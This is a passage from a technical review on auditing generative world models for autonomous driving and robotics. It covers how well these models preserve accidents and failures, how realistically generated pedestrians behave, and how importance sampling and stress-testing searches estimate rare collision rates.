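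Strict marking explains very little of the systems' low outcome scores. A strict reviewer might mark down a realistic video for showing a different accident from the expected one, such as oil spitting instead of catching fire. To check this, two new reviewers watched the 1,385 videos in which the scene and trigger had succeeded but the outcome had scored zero. They found another plausible hazard in 117 (8.5%), and the other 1,268 ended harmlessly. Experts also wrote lists of acceptable endings for 180 cases, which raised the systems' average outcome scores by only 0.02 to 0.06.

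Some clips may be too short to show the harm. Veo and Sora made eight-second clips, and the other four systems made clips of about five seconds. According to the source documents, harm begins within three seconds of the trigger in 94% of cases. But if a robot takes four seconds to reach the pot, a five-second clip leaves only one second after that. Lai and colleagues did not measure how much time remained after each trigger, and only Veo and Sora, which made the longer clips, completed any chains. An auditor should extend a clip that stops before the harm was due, or leave it out of the count.

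Another of their experiments makes short clips a less likely explanation. When they added the expected consequence to the instruction in 200 cases, the six systems showed it in 84% to 94.5% of them. The marking was looser, since the harm only had to appear, but these systems can evidently draw the accident within their usual clip length when asked. By contrast, Seo and colleagues could not steer the version of Vista without collision training into a crash at all. The ability to draw an accident on request is little use for training an agent, because the harm has to follow from the agent's actions, without an added instruction such as "the oil catches fire".

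### One changed condition

A system that made oil splash in every kitchen would score very well on the 909 cases. To rule this out, Lai and colleagues wrote safe versions of 72 cases, each differing from the original in a single causal condition. In one pair, the robot puts food into hot oil, and the food is frozen in the dangerous version but thawed and dried in the safe one. An expert checked that the changed condition determined whether the situation was dangerous.

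Veo carried out both versions properly in 68 pairs. It generated serious harm in 16 of the dangerous versions (23.5%) and two of the safe ones (2.9%), so it missed most of the accidents, but those it did generate were mostly in the dangerous versions. In 16 pairs only one version ended in harm, and in 15 of those it was the dangerous one. If the condition made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tries. Sora carried out both versions properly in 52 pairs and generated serious harm in nine of the dangerous versions and one of the safe ones.

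The other four systems generated no serious harm in either version. On the safe half alone they look flawless.

Automated reviewers are not yet a good substitute for people in judging how danger ends. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3.0 Pro with their human reviewers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 for agreement on outcomes. A newer Gemini reached 0.51. When Gemini 3.0 Pro screened videos for scene and trigger, it passed 1,189, compared with 1,986 passed by people. An auditor could use such a program to sort clips for review, but people should label the endings.

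### Robots that ought to drop things

In robot manipulation, the bad ending is often just a failed task, such as a dropped apple. *MiraBench* manufactures these endings by spoiling actions that worked. It takes a successful recording, keeps the first image and alters the commands in one of six ways:

- weaken the hand's grip by half
- open the hand while it is carrying the object
- run the hand's movements ahead of the arm's, so that it lets go too soon
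- make the arms shake during contact
- bend the wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees
- make the arm overshoot by 30%.

The benchmark measures optimism bias as the probability that the model shows the task succeeding under an altered action that would fail in reality. Failure preservation is one minus that probability. To score a clip, a vision-language model compares it with the clip from the unaltered action at seven moments between 81% and 97% of the way through, when a dropped object should be obvious. If the object is in the same place in both clips at most of these moments, the altered clip counts as optimistic.

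*MiraBench* tested 12 configurations of world models. The table shows some of them, along with how often each completed the normal task.

| Model | Control | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training | Motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
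| The same, after further training | Motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

The further training, on demonstrations by a humanoid robot that were nearly all successful, made both sizes of DreamDojo far better at normal tasks. Afterwards, the smaller one preserved fewer than half as many failures, while the larger one had already predicted success so often that its score didn't change. *MiraBench* concludes that training on successes improves ordinary performance without teaching a model what failure looks like.

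The final scores support this, since a model that completes 92% of normal tasks but preserves only 13% to 23% of failures is clearly optimistic. The drop from 48.7% is less certain. The smaller DreamDojo completed only 14% of normal tasks before the extra training, so the altered clip usually had no successful clip to differ from, and two messy clips that happened to differ could be counted as a preserved failure. Wan 2.1 has the same problem to a lesser degree. Most of the published scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 clips per model. If so, one clip changes a score by 2.6 points.

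Scores for text and motor commands are not comparable, because the text prompts describe the fault in words, which are much easier to follow than a change in a column of numbers. One prompt, for example, tells the robot to let go of the apple before it reaches the crate. Two other sample prompts describe attempts that succeed. In one, the robot grasps the apple with a bent wrist and places it in the crate, and in the other, the arm overshoots, corrects itself and grasps the object. A model that followed either prompt would show a success, and the benchmark would wrongly mark it as optimistic.

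*MiraBench* also assumes that each alteration would make the task fail under correct physics, but a hand may well hold a light cloth with half its usual grip. The crash recordings don't have this weakness because they show real collisions.

### Realistic failures after training on successes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, report a result that seems to contradict *MiraBench*. They trained their robot world model, Prophet, on a large mixture of robot recordings, then fine-tuned it using only successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real manipulation recordings. Prophet still generated realistic failures on BRIDGE, in which arms stopped short of their target or drifted away after touching it.

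The two results may be compatible, because some failures depend on position and others on force. If the commands take a gripper to a point three centimetres short of a cup, a model that draws the arm accurately will show a miss, even if its training data contained no misses. A weak grip leaves the arm's path unchanged, so to show that failure the model must have learned something about friction and weight. If this explanation is right, training only on successes would hurt a model's ability to show failures of force more than failures of position. It would also fit the driving results, since when Vista and GEM failed to show the crash, it was most often because they didn't follow the supplied path. Nobody has tested the explanation directly.

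Prophet's earlier training is another possible explanation, since that much broader mixture may have included failed attempts. For LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also added recordings of a trained policy at work, which presumably failed sometimes. Their evidence consists of example videos, with no count of how many failing actions produced a failing video. The videos show that fine-tuning on successes doesn't always remove a model's ability to generate failures, but they can't show that Prophet generates failures as often as it should, because a model with a failure-preservation score of 13% could also produce many good examples.

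Two of their methods would help an auditor get that count. On LIBERO, they ran the same policy with identical actions in the physics simulator and in Prophet, and used the simulator's record of success or failure to train an automated judge. An auditor could use the same set-up to count how often the simulator records a failure while the world model shows a success. This would supply as many known failures as the auditor needs without breaking a robot, although they are only as reliable as the simulator's physics.

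The other method compares movement. Zhang and colleagues calculated the optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames, in real and generated videos of the same action. In one example, a rival model was supposed to close a drawer but left it partly open. Its picture-quality scores were only slightly worse than Prophet's, but the difference in flow was much larger. The method needs a real video to compare against, which an auditor has when testing against recorded crashes.

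### Safe partners for the pedestrian and the van

The best safe case differs from the dangerous one only in whatever prevents the harm. Suppose a starting frame shows a pedestrian stepping into the lane 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h. The car reaches the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds if it carries on, but it can stop within about 14 metres if it brakes. The auditor can run both actions from the same frame, 50 times each, with fresh noise for every run.

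| Collisions when carrying on | Collisions when braking | What an agent would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 | Braking prevents the crash |
| 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 | Carrying on is safe |
| 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | Braking hardly helps |

The last row shows why excessive pessimism is dangerous too. If the pedestrian gets hit whatever the car does, the world has excellent collision recall, but the agent has almost no reason to brake.

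Continuing ahead wouldn't always cause a collision in reality, because some people jump back or run clear. An auditor who wants a target collision rate near 100% should choose frames where the person has no time to escape, and use recorded cases to set the target for other frames.

Changing the action tests whether the model responds to the car, while changing the scene, for instance by having the same person wait at the kerb, tests whether it responds to the pedestrian. Recorded near misses are the hardest safe cases because they look just like crashes until the last second or so. They should come from the same kind of camera as the crashes, or the model may tell the two apart by picture quality. Developers can also repair a model by training it on replayed pairs like these, but a pair used in training can no longer serve as a test.

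An audit needs more safe cases than crashes, but safe cases are easy to collect. A hundred crashes are enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. By the rule of three, showing that the false-collision rate is below 1% takes 300 safe cases with no false collisions. The crashes also need to be sorted by scenario class. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gives a single figure of 86% for all kinds of road user, which a model could reach by handling rear-end collisions well and pedestrians badly.

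## Checking how generated people behave

Unlike a parked van, a pedestrian may respond to an approaching car by waiting, hurrying, waving the driver on or stepping back, and a child won't always respond as an adult would. A generated world can have the right number of pedestrians and correctly show what happens when a car hits one, but still have them behave in ways that real pedestrians don't.

An audit of generated people covers who appears, what they do unprovoked, and how they respond when the agent acts. On the street with the van, an auditor would check whether any of the pedestrians are children, how often someone runs into the road, and whether a person who has stepped out reacts differently when a car slows than when it doesn't.

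### Who appears

Appelle and Lynch (2025), in *PEDRA*, tested five open video models, all general models rather than driving ones, on scenes of public places. A language model wrote 180 prompts, and each video model made five videos per prompt. Prompts for sparse, moderate and crowded scenes produced about 5, 24 and 75 people per frame, so the models could evidently adjust crowd size on request. But people also merged, vanished while walking or passed through each other. These faults were worst in the background, where each person filled only a few pixels, as a distant pedestrian does in a car's camera.

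The choice of training data may explain some of this. Appelle and Lynch note that Wan2.1's developers removed crowded street scenes from its training videos, and that HunyuanVideo's developers left out clips with more than five people during some fine-tuning. A driving model built on a video model like these can have the same gaps. In *CausalDrive*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a driving world model on a version of Wan2.1, but they then trained it on 1,700 hours of driving video, which may have partly filled the gap.

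*PEDRA* treats all pedestrians alike, so it doesn't show whether generated streets contain enough children, wheelchair users or road workers. An auditor can get each group's real share from a labelled driving dataset such as nuScenes, which has separate labels for children, construction workers and wheelchairs. The auditor should count individuals rather than labels, because nuScenes annotators label each object twice a second, so one wheelchair user in view for 20 seconds produces 40 labels. Shares also vary by place and hour. A dataset recorded on weekday mornings in a business district will contain few children, and so will the streets generated by a world model that copies it faithfully.

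An audit also needs to check whether road workers appear beside cones, lorries and closed lanes, where they matter most. A worker walking along an ordinary pavement adds to the count of road workers but gives the agent no practice with roadworks.

An audit of a robot's workspace should count the people who come within reach of the arm, such as a colleague leaning over the table, a cleaner passing behind or a child grabbing a toy. Recordings made to teach a robot a task are a poor source for this count, because the operator may well restart the recording if somebody walks into the shot. A fixed camera in the kitchen or warehouse where the robot will work gives a better estimate of the rate, in visits per hour.

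### Detectors that miss some people more often

An auditor who counts people with an automatic detector also has to allow for it missing some groups more often than others. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. One of those studies also found more misses for people with darker skin, especially at night. The studies used older detectors, so the gaps may be smaller now, but an auditor should measure them for the detector in use.

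Suppose 50 of every 1,000 generated pedestrians are children, which matches the real share of 5%. A detector that finds 90% of the adults and 60% of the children will count 855 adults and 30 children. Children then seem to make up 3.4% of pedestrians, and the auditor wrongly concludes that about a third of the children are missing.

Running the same detector on real footage cancels this error only if it misses the same proportion of each group there as it does in generated footage. In *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025), a standard tracking program often missed generated pedestrians, probably in part because they looked unlike the real people in its training data. The researchers also ran it on the real videos, and kept generating clips until they had at least 1,000 detections per scene. That gave them enough data on how people walk, but adding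 clips until detections reach a target discards the information an auditor needs about how many people appear.

People missed during labelling can also be missing from the generated world. The standard version of OmniDreams takes its pedestrians from supplied boxes, so if an automatic labeller misses a child in the source recording, the generated street won't contain that child.

### What people do unprovoked

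Ordinary walking is the easiest behaviour to measure. In *PEDRA*, generated pedestrians averaged 0.38 to 0.80 metres per second, depending on the model, compared with 0.91 in ten real datasets. Generated people were within ten centimetres of each other in 2.7% to 9.9% of detections, compared with 1.2% in the real data. Denser crowds explain part of that difference, but the rate reached 1.7% even in sparse generated scenes.

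Rare behaviour barely changes averages like these. For videos that started from a real frame, Appelle and Lynch compared whole distributions of walking speed in generated and real videos. Their score is the average amount by which speeds would have to shift for the two distributions to match, divided by the spread of the real speeds. If a model lost the fastest 1% of people, and they moved faster than the rest by five times that spread, its score would worsen by about 0.05. The five models' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.81.

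So an auditor has to count unusual conduct directly, using a rate measured on real streets for the same kind of place and time.

| Conduct | Real rate to measure | What to check in a generated clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden crossing | Per pedestrian near the kerb | The person moves continuously and doesn't appear in mid-stride |
| Wrong-way cycling | Per cyclist passing | The rider doesn't swap sides or turn round between frames |
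| Hand signals | Per worker or officer directing traffic | Other road users obey the signal |
| Signs of intoxication | Per pedestrian, by hour of the night | The unsteady walk continues after the person passes behind something |
| Blocking or teasing a vehicle | Per hour of driverless operation | The person stays when the car stops |

Suppose observers find that 3% of cyclists on certain streets ride the wrong way, but only two of 400 generated cyclists do so on similar streets. At the observed rate, the expected number is 12, and chance would produce two or fewer only about once in 2,000 tries, so wrong-way riders are too rare in the generated world.

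Intoxication is harder to check because a camera can't measure alcohol. Observers should record what they can see, such as swaying or stepping off the kerb without looking, and apply the same rule to real and generated clips. For hand signals, the meaning matters more than the arm movement. An auditor can generate the same junction with an officer holding up a palm and with the officer waving traffic through. If the other cars do the same thing both times, the signal isn't affecting them.

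Quality filters are especially likely to remove unusual behaviour. A cyclist riding against the traffic resembles a common error of video models, and a child sprinting from behind a van accelerates so abruptly that the clip may get a low realism score. A developer who deletes the strangest clips to clean up a dataset will also delete some real behaviour. It is safer to reject only clips that show something impossible, such as a body passing through a car door.

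### People who interfere on purpose

Recordings from cars with human drivers will contain little deliberate interference, however many hours a developer collects. People who step in front of a driverless car to make it brake, or put a cone on its bonnet, often do so because nobody is at the wheel. A driverless car operator's incident log is a better source, though it will leave out pranks that the car handled without stopping or calling for help.

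Some behaviour also lasts longer than many models can generate. A person may block a car for several minutes, but Genie 4 supports around a minute of continuous interaction, and many driving models generate only a few seconds. An agent practising in such clips can learn to stop for someone in its way, but not what to do if the person is still there after three minutes.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

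The best-known test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). Entrants receive recorded traffic scenes and simulate how everyone moves next, as paths on a map, not video. According to *ECoSim* (2026), they produce 32 eight-second rollouts of each scene, with up to 128 road users in each.

The scoring program then calculates how likely the recorded motion was under those rollouts. It uses nine features:

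- **movement:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- **interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- **the map:** leaving the road and distance to its edge.

For each feature, the program makes a histogram of the simulated values and uses the share in the same bin as the recorded value as the likelihood. If a real pedestrian walked at 1.4 metres per second and 20% of the simulated speeds fall in the bin containing that speed, the likelihood is 0.2. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average over features and scenes, with extra weight on collisions.

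Results published in 2026 lie in a fairly narrow range. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves, 0.725 when the researchers also used a little human data, and 0.755 for SMART-tiny, a model that imitates human recordings. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 on the official 2025 test. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The scoring changed between those editions, so small differences across years mean little.

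A higher score also doesn't guarantee safer or more capable road users. SMART-tiny scored highest of the three, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than the self-play agents.

### How losing the rarest 1% can raise a score

A simpler contest might use 1,000 recorded scenes, each with one pedestrian at the kerb. In ten scenes the pedestrian suddenly runs into the road, and nothing beforehand shows which ten. The only feature scored is whether the pedestrian runs, and the score is the average likelihood of what really happened.

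| Model | Likelihood in 990 ordinary scenes | Likelihood in 10 scenes with a runner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1% of people run | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| Defective: nobody ever runs | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |

The defective model gets the better score because its small gains in every ordinary scene outweigh its complete failure in the other ten. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods over all the scenes would prevent this, because a single likelihood of zero would make the average negative infinity.

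WOSAC has nine features, so the defective model wouldn't necessarily score higher there. But because each scene's score lies between 0 and 1, failing completely in 1% of scenes can lower the average by at most 0.01, a third of the gap between 0.725 and 0.755. Thirty-two rollouts are also too few to reveal rare conduct in any one scene, since even the correct model would produce no runner in 72% of scenes.

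The challenge may not score the pedestrian behind the van. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the challenge scores only selected road users and favours those with a long valid recording after the start, so someone who emerges late and soon disappears is less likely to qualify. The paper usefully supplements these scores with rates of abnormal events among all moving road users.

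The challenge's main limitation is that it compares simulated motion with a single recorded outcome, which depended on how the recorded car drove. It can't show how people would have responded if that car had driven differently.

### Reactions in generated video

Two video studies from November 2026 test generated behaviour directly, but both measure vehicles rather than people. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is a driving model trained to estimate how surrounding road users would move given the car's planned path, and then to generate video that fits the estimate. The researchers changed the car's path and asked 34 people to compare the model's clips with those of five other models. The raters preferred *ReactDrive*'s reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons.

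That is a large margin over the other models, but the raters had no recording of what real people would have done, and the automatic measures covered only detected vehicles, not pedestrians. The model also estimates everyone's movements only once for a given scene and path. Wang and colleagues trained it with a penalty on absolute error, which favours the middle of the possible outcomes. If one pedestrian in a hundred runs, the middle outcome is that a pedestrian doesn't run. Fresh noise changes the images but not the estimated movements, so an auditor could generate thousands of clips and rarely see a pedestrian run.

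*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate the camera view together with a simple map seen from above. Repeating one scene and one manoeuvre with different random seeds gave a collision in one clip and none in another, so the model can produce more than one response. In 375 comparisons under changed manoeuvres, people found the other vehicles more realistic in *BirdDreams* 57% of the time and in a version without the map 24% of the time. They complained of missing reactions in *BirdDreams* in 11% of comparisons and in the version without the map in 19%. The last two figures aren't failure rates, because people listed faults only in the clip they liked less. The maps also show pedestrians, but the question was about vehicles.

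Neither study therefore shows how a generated pedestrian responds to a car.

### When everybody gives way

A simulator that replays recorded paths is unrealistic because the people in it don't react. A following car, for example, will drive into an agent that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. Developers try to remove such collisions, but they can go too far and produce people who always give way.

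Suppose an agent gains one point for pushing past a pedestrian who has started to cross, and loses 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian. If one in 50 real pedestrians fails to get out of the way, pushing past loses about 19 points on average, so the agent learns to wait. If every generated pedestrian steps back, pushing past always gains a point. The agent then never experiences a collision, even though the world might be able to depict one perfectly, because the generated pedestrians always prevent it.

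Common measures can encourage this error. Yan and colleagues forced the car to cut in on others and counted how often the other drivers slowed down. They report 12.5% for Vista and 82% for *CausalDrive* with a text prompt for polite behaviour. They treat a higher figure as better. In every row of their results, the yielding rate and the "false collision" rate add up to 100%, so the test appears to count every failure to yield as a simulator error. Real drivers sometimes don't yield, but a world in which every driver always yielded would get a perfect score. *ReactDrive* likewise treats a lower collision rate as better, even under changed manoeuvres that might well cause a real crash.

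Generated people should give way as often as real people do in the same situation, but Yan and colleagues don't report how often that is. An auditor could still use their prompt, adjusting the mix of polite and aggressive scenes until it matched recorded behaviour. A driving policy they trained in *CausalDrive* had slightly fewer at-fault collisions than the original policy on NAVSIM, where other road users follow their recorded paths. This is some evidence that the trained policy isn't pushy, though only in ordinary recorded scenes.

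### One scene, a cautious car and an assertive one

To test whether generated people yield too much, an auditor runs the same scene with a car that slows down and with a car that holds its speed, then compares the generated people's responses with recordings of real people in both situations.

The person has to be visible before the two runs diverge. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, showed why, using 186 cases in the simulator CARLA. Each case included an event such as a car emerging from a side street or cutting in. They changed the test car's speed and asked two world models to predict the new view. On a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 matches the correct video, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. When the event came after the frames supplied to the models, they had no way of knowing about it, so it often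 vanished from the new version. In a test of pedestrians, an auditor could mistake such a disappearance for a peaceful response. (The researchers also collected ten pedestrian crossings but left them out as too few, and every other road user followed a script, so the study doesn't test reactions.)

The test itself has four steps:

1. **Collect real encounters of one kind.** For example, find recordings of people who have just stepped past a parked van, with an approaching car 20 to 30 metres away.
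2. **Sort them by what the driver did.** Put drivers who slowed in one group and drivers who held their speed in the other.
3. **Generate both versions.** Start from a frame in which the person is visible, and run the cautious and assertive actions with fresh noise. Use many different scenes.
4. **Label the responses.** Reviewers record what the person did without knowing which clips are generated, as far as picture quality allows. Clips in which the person vanishes go in a separate column.

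These invented percentages show what over-yielding would look like:

| Person's response | Car slows: recorded | Car slows: generated | Car holds speed: recorded | Car holds speed: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in front of the car | 72 | 70 | 20 | 2 |
| Waits beside the van | 24 | 26 | 62 | 63 |
| Steps back | 3 | 3 | 15 | 35 |
| Stops in the lane | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With a cautious car, the generated people seem realistic. When the car holds its speed, 23% of real people end up in front of it, but only 2% of generated ones do. An auditor who tested only the cautious car would miss the problem. Two hundred independent runs per column are enough to show a difference this large, but they have a 13% chance of missing a response that one person in a hundred makes.

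The recordings are also biased, because drivers don't choose their speed at random. Many keep their speed because the pedestrian has already stopped or made eye contact. Recorded people will therefore seem more willing to give way than they would be to a car that kept going regardless, and the comparison will understate how much generated people over-yield. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in general, observing what follows an action is equivalent to testing its effect only if the choice of action reveals nothing more about the scene. An auditor can reduce the bias by matching encounters on the person's speed and gaze direction before the driver acted. Trials with a pedestrian dummy can't supply the missing evidence, because a dummy doesn't react.

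The same comparison works for a robot arm that reaches for a cup slowly or quickly while somebody's hand rests beside the cup. If generated people always pull their hands away in time, the robot never practises waiting for them.

To test deliberate interference, the auditor places a person in front of a stopped car, then has the car either wait or creep forward at walking pace. Some real people will move and others will stay where they are. If the generated person always steps aside when the car creeps forward, an agent trained there will learn to drive at people who block it.

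## Searching for dangers that random sampling misses

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 2,000, and the car under test hits one in 50 of those pedestrians. The chance of a collision at any one van is 1 in 100,000. An auditor who generates encounters at random will spend nearly all the computing time on vans where nobody steps out. Search methods change which encounters the world produces, so the auditor finds collisions much sooner.

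### Ten million runs or nine hundred

If an event has probability p and an auditor makes n independent random runs, the auditor can estimate p by dividing the number of hits by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so its relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pn)), which is very nearly 1/√(pn) for a rare event. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% requires about 100 hits. If the event is a collision that happens in 1 of every 100,000 runs, that means 10 million runs. With a driving model that takes 23 seconds to generate each clip, those runs would take one graphics processor more than seven years.

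Importance sampling, the weighting that corrects the rewards in an enriched training world, can also cut the cost of a search. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in the ordinary world and q(x) its probability in an altered world where collisions are common. The probability of a collision is the sum of P(x) over every run that contains one. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves that sum unchanged:

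Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × P(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, where each run with a collision counts as P(x)/q(x) and every other run counts as zero. The estimate is therefore

(1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x),

summed over the hits. It is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every run in which a collision can happen.

Now suppose that all the collisions come from the fifth of step-outs that happen less than ten metres ahead, so that one in ten of these close step-outs ends in a collision. The auditor puts a close step-out into every run. Ordinarily only one van in 10,000 has one, so each collision gets a weight of 1/10,000. With equal weights, the relative error over n runs depends only on the collision rate, which is now 0.1. The error is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or √(9/n), which reaches 10% at n = 900. The auditor should see about 90 collisions in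 900 runs, and multiplying that share by the weight gives 1 in 100,000 again.

| What the auditor puts into every run | Runs ending in a collision | Weight of each hit | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 million |
| A step-out at any distance | 1 in 50 | 1/2,000 | 4,900 |
| A step-out less than 10 m ahead | 1 in 10 | 1/10,000 | 900 |

### One cyclist among 900 runs

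Equal weights are an ideal, because achieving them requires knowing in advance where the collisions are. Suppose wrong-way cyclists cause as many collisions as pedestrians do, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000, but the altered world still produces a cyclist collision only once in 100,000 runs. In 99 audits out of 100, the 900 runs will contain no cyclist collision, and the auditor will report half the true rate with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the remaining audit, a cyclist collision will appear with a weight of 1. It will count as much as 10,000 pedestrian collisions and raise the estimate to about 56 times the true rate.

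*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often language models produce rare outputs such as harmful text. It uses the term under-coverage for this problem, in which the event becomes more frequent overall but some ways of reaching it do not, and their huge weights can ruin the estimate. The paper therefore looks for a sampling distribution that makes every way of reaching the event more likely by a similar factor. In vehicle testing, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a mixture of distributions that covers the most likely scenario in each dangerous region, but this helps only with regions that somebody has already found.

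*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees on the margin of error that hold for a finite number of runs. But Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities, two standard tools for such guarantees, need an upper limit on the weights, which the auditor can't determine from the observed weights. In the cyclist example, 99 out of 100 audits would produce no weight above 1/10,000.

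### Adaptive stress testing

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the most likely way for a system to fail, and used the method on a prototype that prevents mid-air collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, brought it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It works as follows:

1. The tester lists what chance decides in the simulator, here the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings.
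2. At each time step, a search program chooses those values in place of the random number generator.
3. Each choice costs points, and the further it is from the average, the more it costs.
4. A run that ends without a collision loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. A collision costs nothing.
5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning improves the choices.

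The best-scoring run reaches a collision through the least unusual sequence of choices. The distance penalty helps early on because it scores a near miss higher than a wide one. Koren and colleagues' car drove at up to 25 mph and ignored anybody not yet in the road. The search found collisions that depended on the car ignoring these people.

Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate the overall probability of failure. A crash rate has to include all the ways of crashing, and little about that total can be inferred from the likelihood of the single most likely path. Which path is most likely also depends on how pedestrians are assumed to behave. In this test they on average held their course whatever the car did, and Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work. Lee's variant for comparing two systems is useful in an audit because it searches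 for failures that occur in one but not the other. A developer can use it to find what a software update made worse.

These early tests used simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a newer method called diffusion-based failure sampling. Both found failures where random testing had found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which extracts the main patterns of variation in a dataset, to find what the sensor errors in the failures had in common. Engineers can replay these patterns in other scenes, which makes them more useful than a collection of individual crashes.

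Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model to generate failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The samples show which kinds of failure are most common, but not, for example, whether crashes happen once in a thousand trips or once in a million. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared this method with the older cross-entropy method. In one junction scenario, the cross-entropy method produced far too many examples of a relatively rare failure and too few of others. The diffusion model matched the true proportions better, scoring 0.89 against 0.64 on a measure of how closely samples follow the real failures.

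A search tool can also miss some dangers. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a single model missed failures involving cars from some arms of a junction, so the researchers had to train a separate model for each scenario.

### Dense deep reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents the best example, among established methods, of a search that still gives a probability. The cars around the vehicle under test almost always drive as cars do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a program gives the most threatening car a learned probability of making a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

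To calculate the weight of a run, divide the ordinary probability of each manoeuvre by its altered probability, then multiply the results across all time steps. If drivers at such a moment normally cut in once in 1,000 times and the program raises this to one in two, a cut-in contributes a factor of 1/500. If the car stays in its lane, the factor is about 2. Unaltered moments contribute exactly 1, so the product stays manageable over a long drive. If the program altered every car at every step, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

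Learning when to intervene is difficult because few moments of driving are dangerous, and these informative moments get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues delete the uncritical moments from the training data and join up what is left, a method they call dense learning. In a preliminary exercise, where the program only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on all the data, made no progress.

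The main experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the test car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives, and measuring that rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. In traffic with hostile manoeuvres, it crashed in about one of every 300 drives. After weighting, the estimate from these drives agreed with the one from ordinary traffic and took an average of 91,000 drives.

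That is about 2,100 times fewer drives, although crashes had become 20,000 times more frequent. The reduction was smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights were unequal. With equal weights, about 9,400 drives would have been enough. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision in 156 and 117 tests, compared with the more than 20 million that ordinary traffic would have required.

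These are crash rates among simulated drivers whose behaviour comes from recordings. The experiments varied only the surrounding vehicles and the roads, so they don't cover the pedestrian and the van. The method also needs the ordinary probability of each manoeuvre, which a video model doesn't supply because it generates a car cutting in without calculating how likely that was.

### Learned traffic and written scenarios

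STRIVE (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) searches for collisions using a traffic model learned from recordings. The model turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path. STRIVE starts with numbers that reproduce a recorded scene, then gradually adjusts them to bring another vehicle into the test car's way, penalising numbers that the traffic model rates as unlikely. Once it finds a collision, it searches for a path that would have let the test car avoid it. Searching inside the traffic model makes the crashes look more like traffic than searching over raw accelerations does. The crashes are still only a set of examples, because STRIVE does not draw them from a known distribution.

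All these searches adjust values that somebody has already made adjustable. A program that varies a pedestrian's acceleration will never add a second child or a ladder falling off the van, but a language model can. *NSF-HRPT* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that use language models. Some turn a written description into simulator commands, and some add hostile conditions to a standard scenario. Others store hostile behaviours that worked and retrieve them later. In a combined approach, the language model reasons about the central threat and a numerical optimiser computes everyone's path.

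Written scenarios are examples too. A language model will give a probability if asked, but the number is not based on a count of simulated runs. Written scenarios are more useful at the start of a search than at the end, since a numerical method can take the child and the ladder and find the timing that makes the car fail.

### Steering the starting noise

In a video model, where the starting noise picks one of the possible futures, finding a collision means finding noise that leads to one. StressDream, the method that Seo and colleagues published in June 2026, does this by repeated small adjustments:

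1. Draw random noise and generate a clip.
2. Show the clip to a vision-language model and ask whether a described event happens in it, such as coffee beans spilling. The score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
3. Calculate how small changes to the clip would raise the score.
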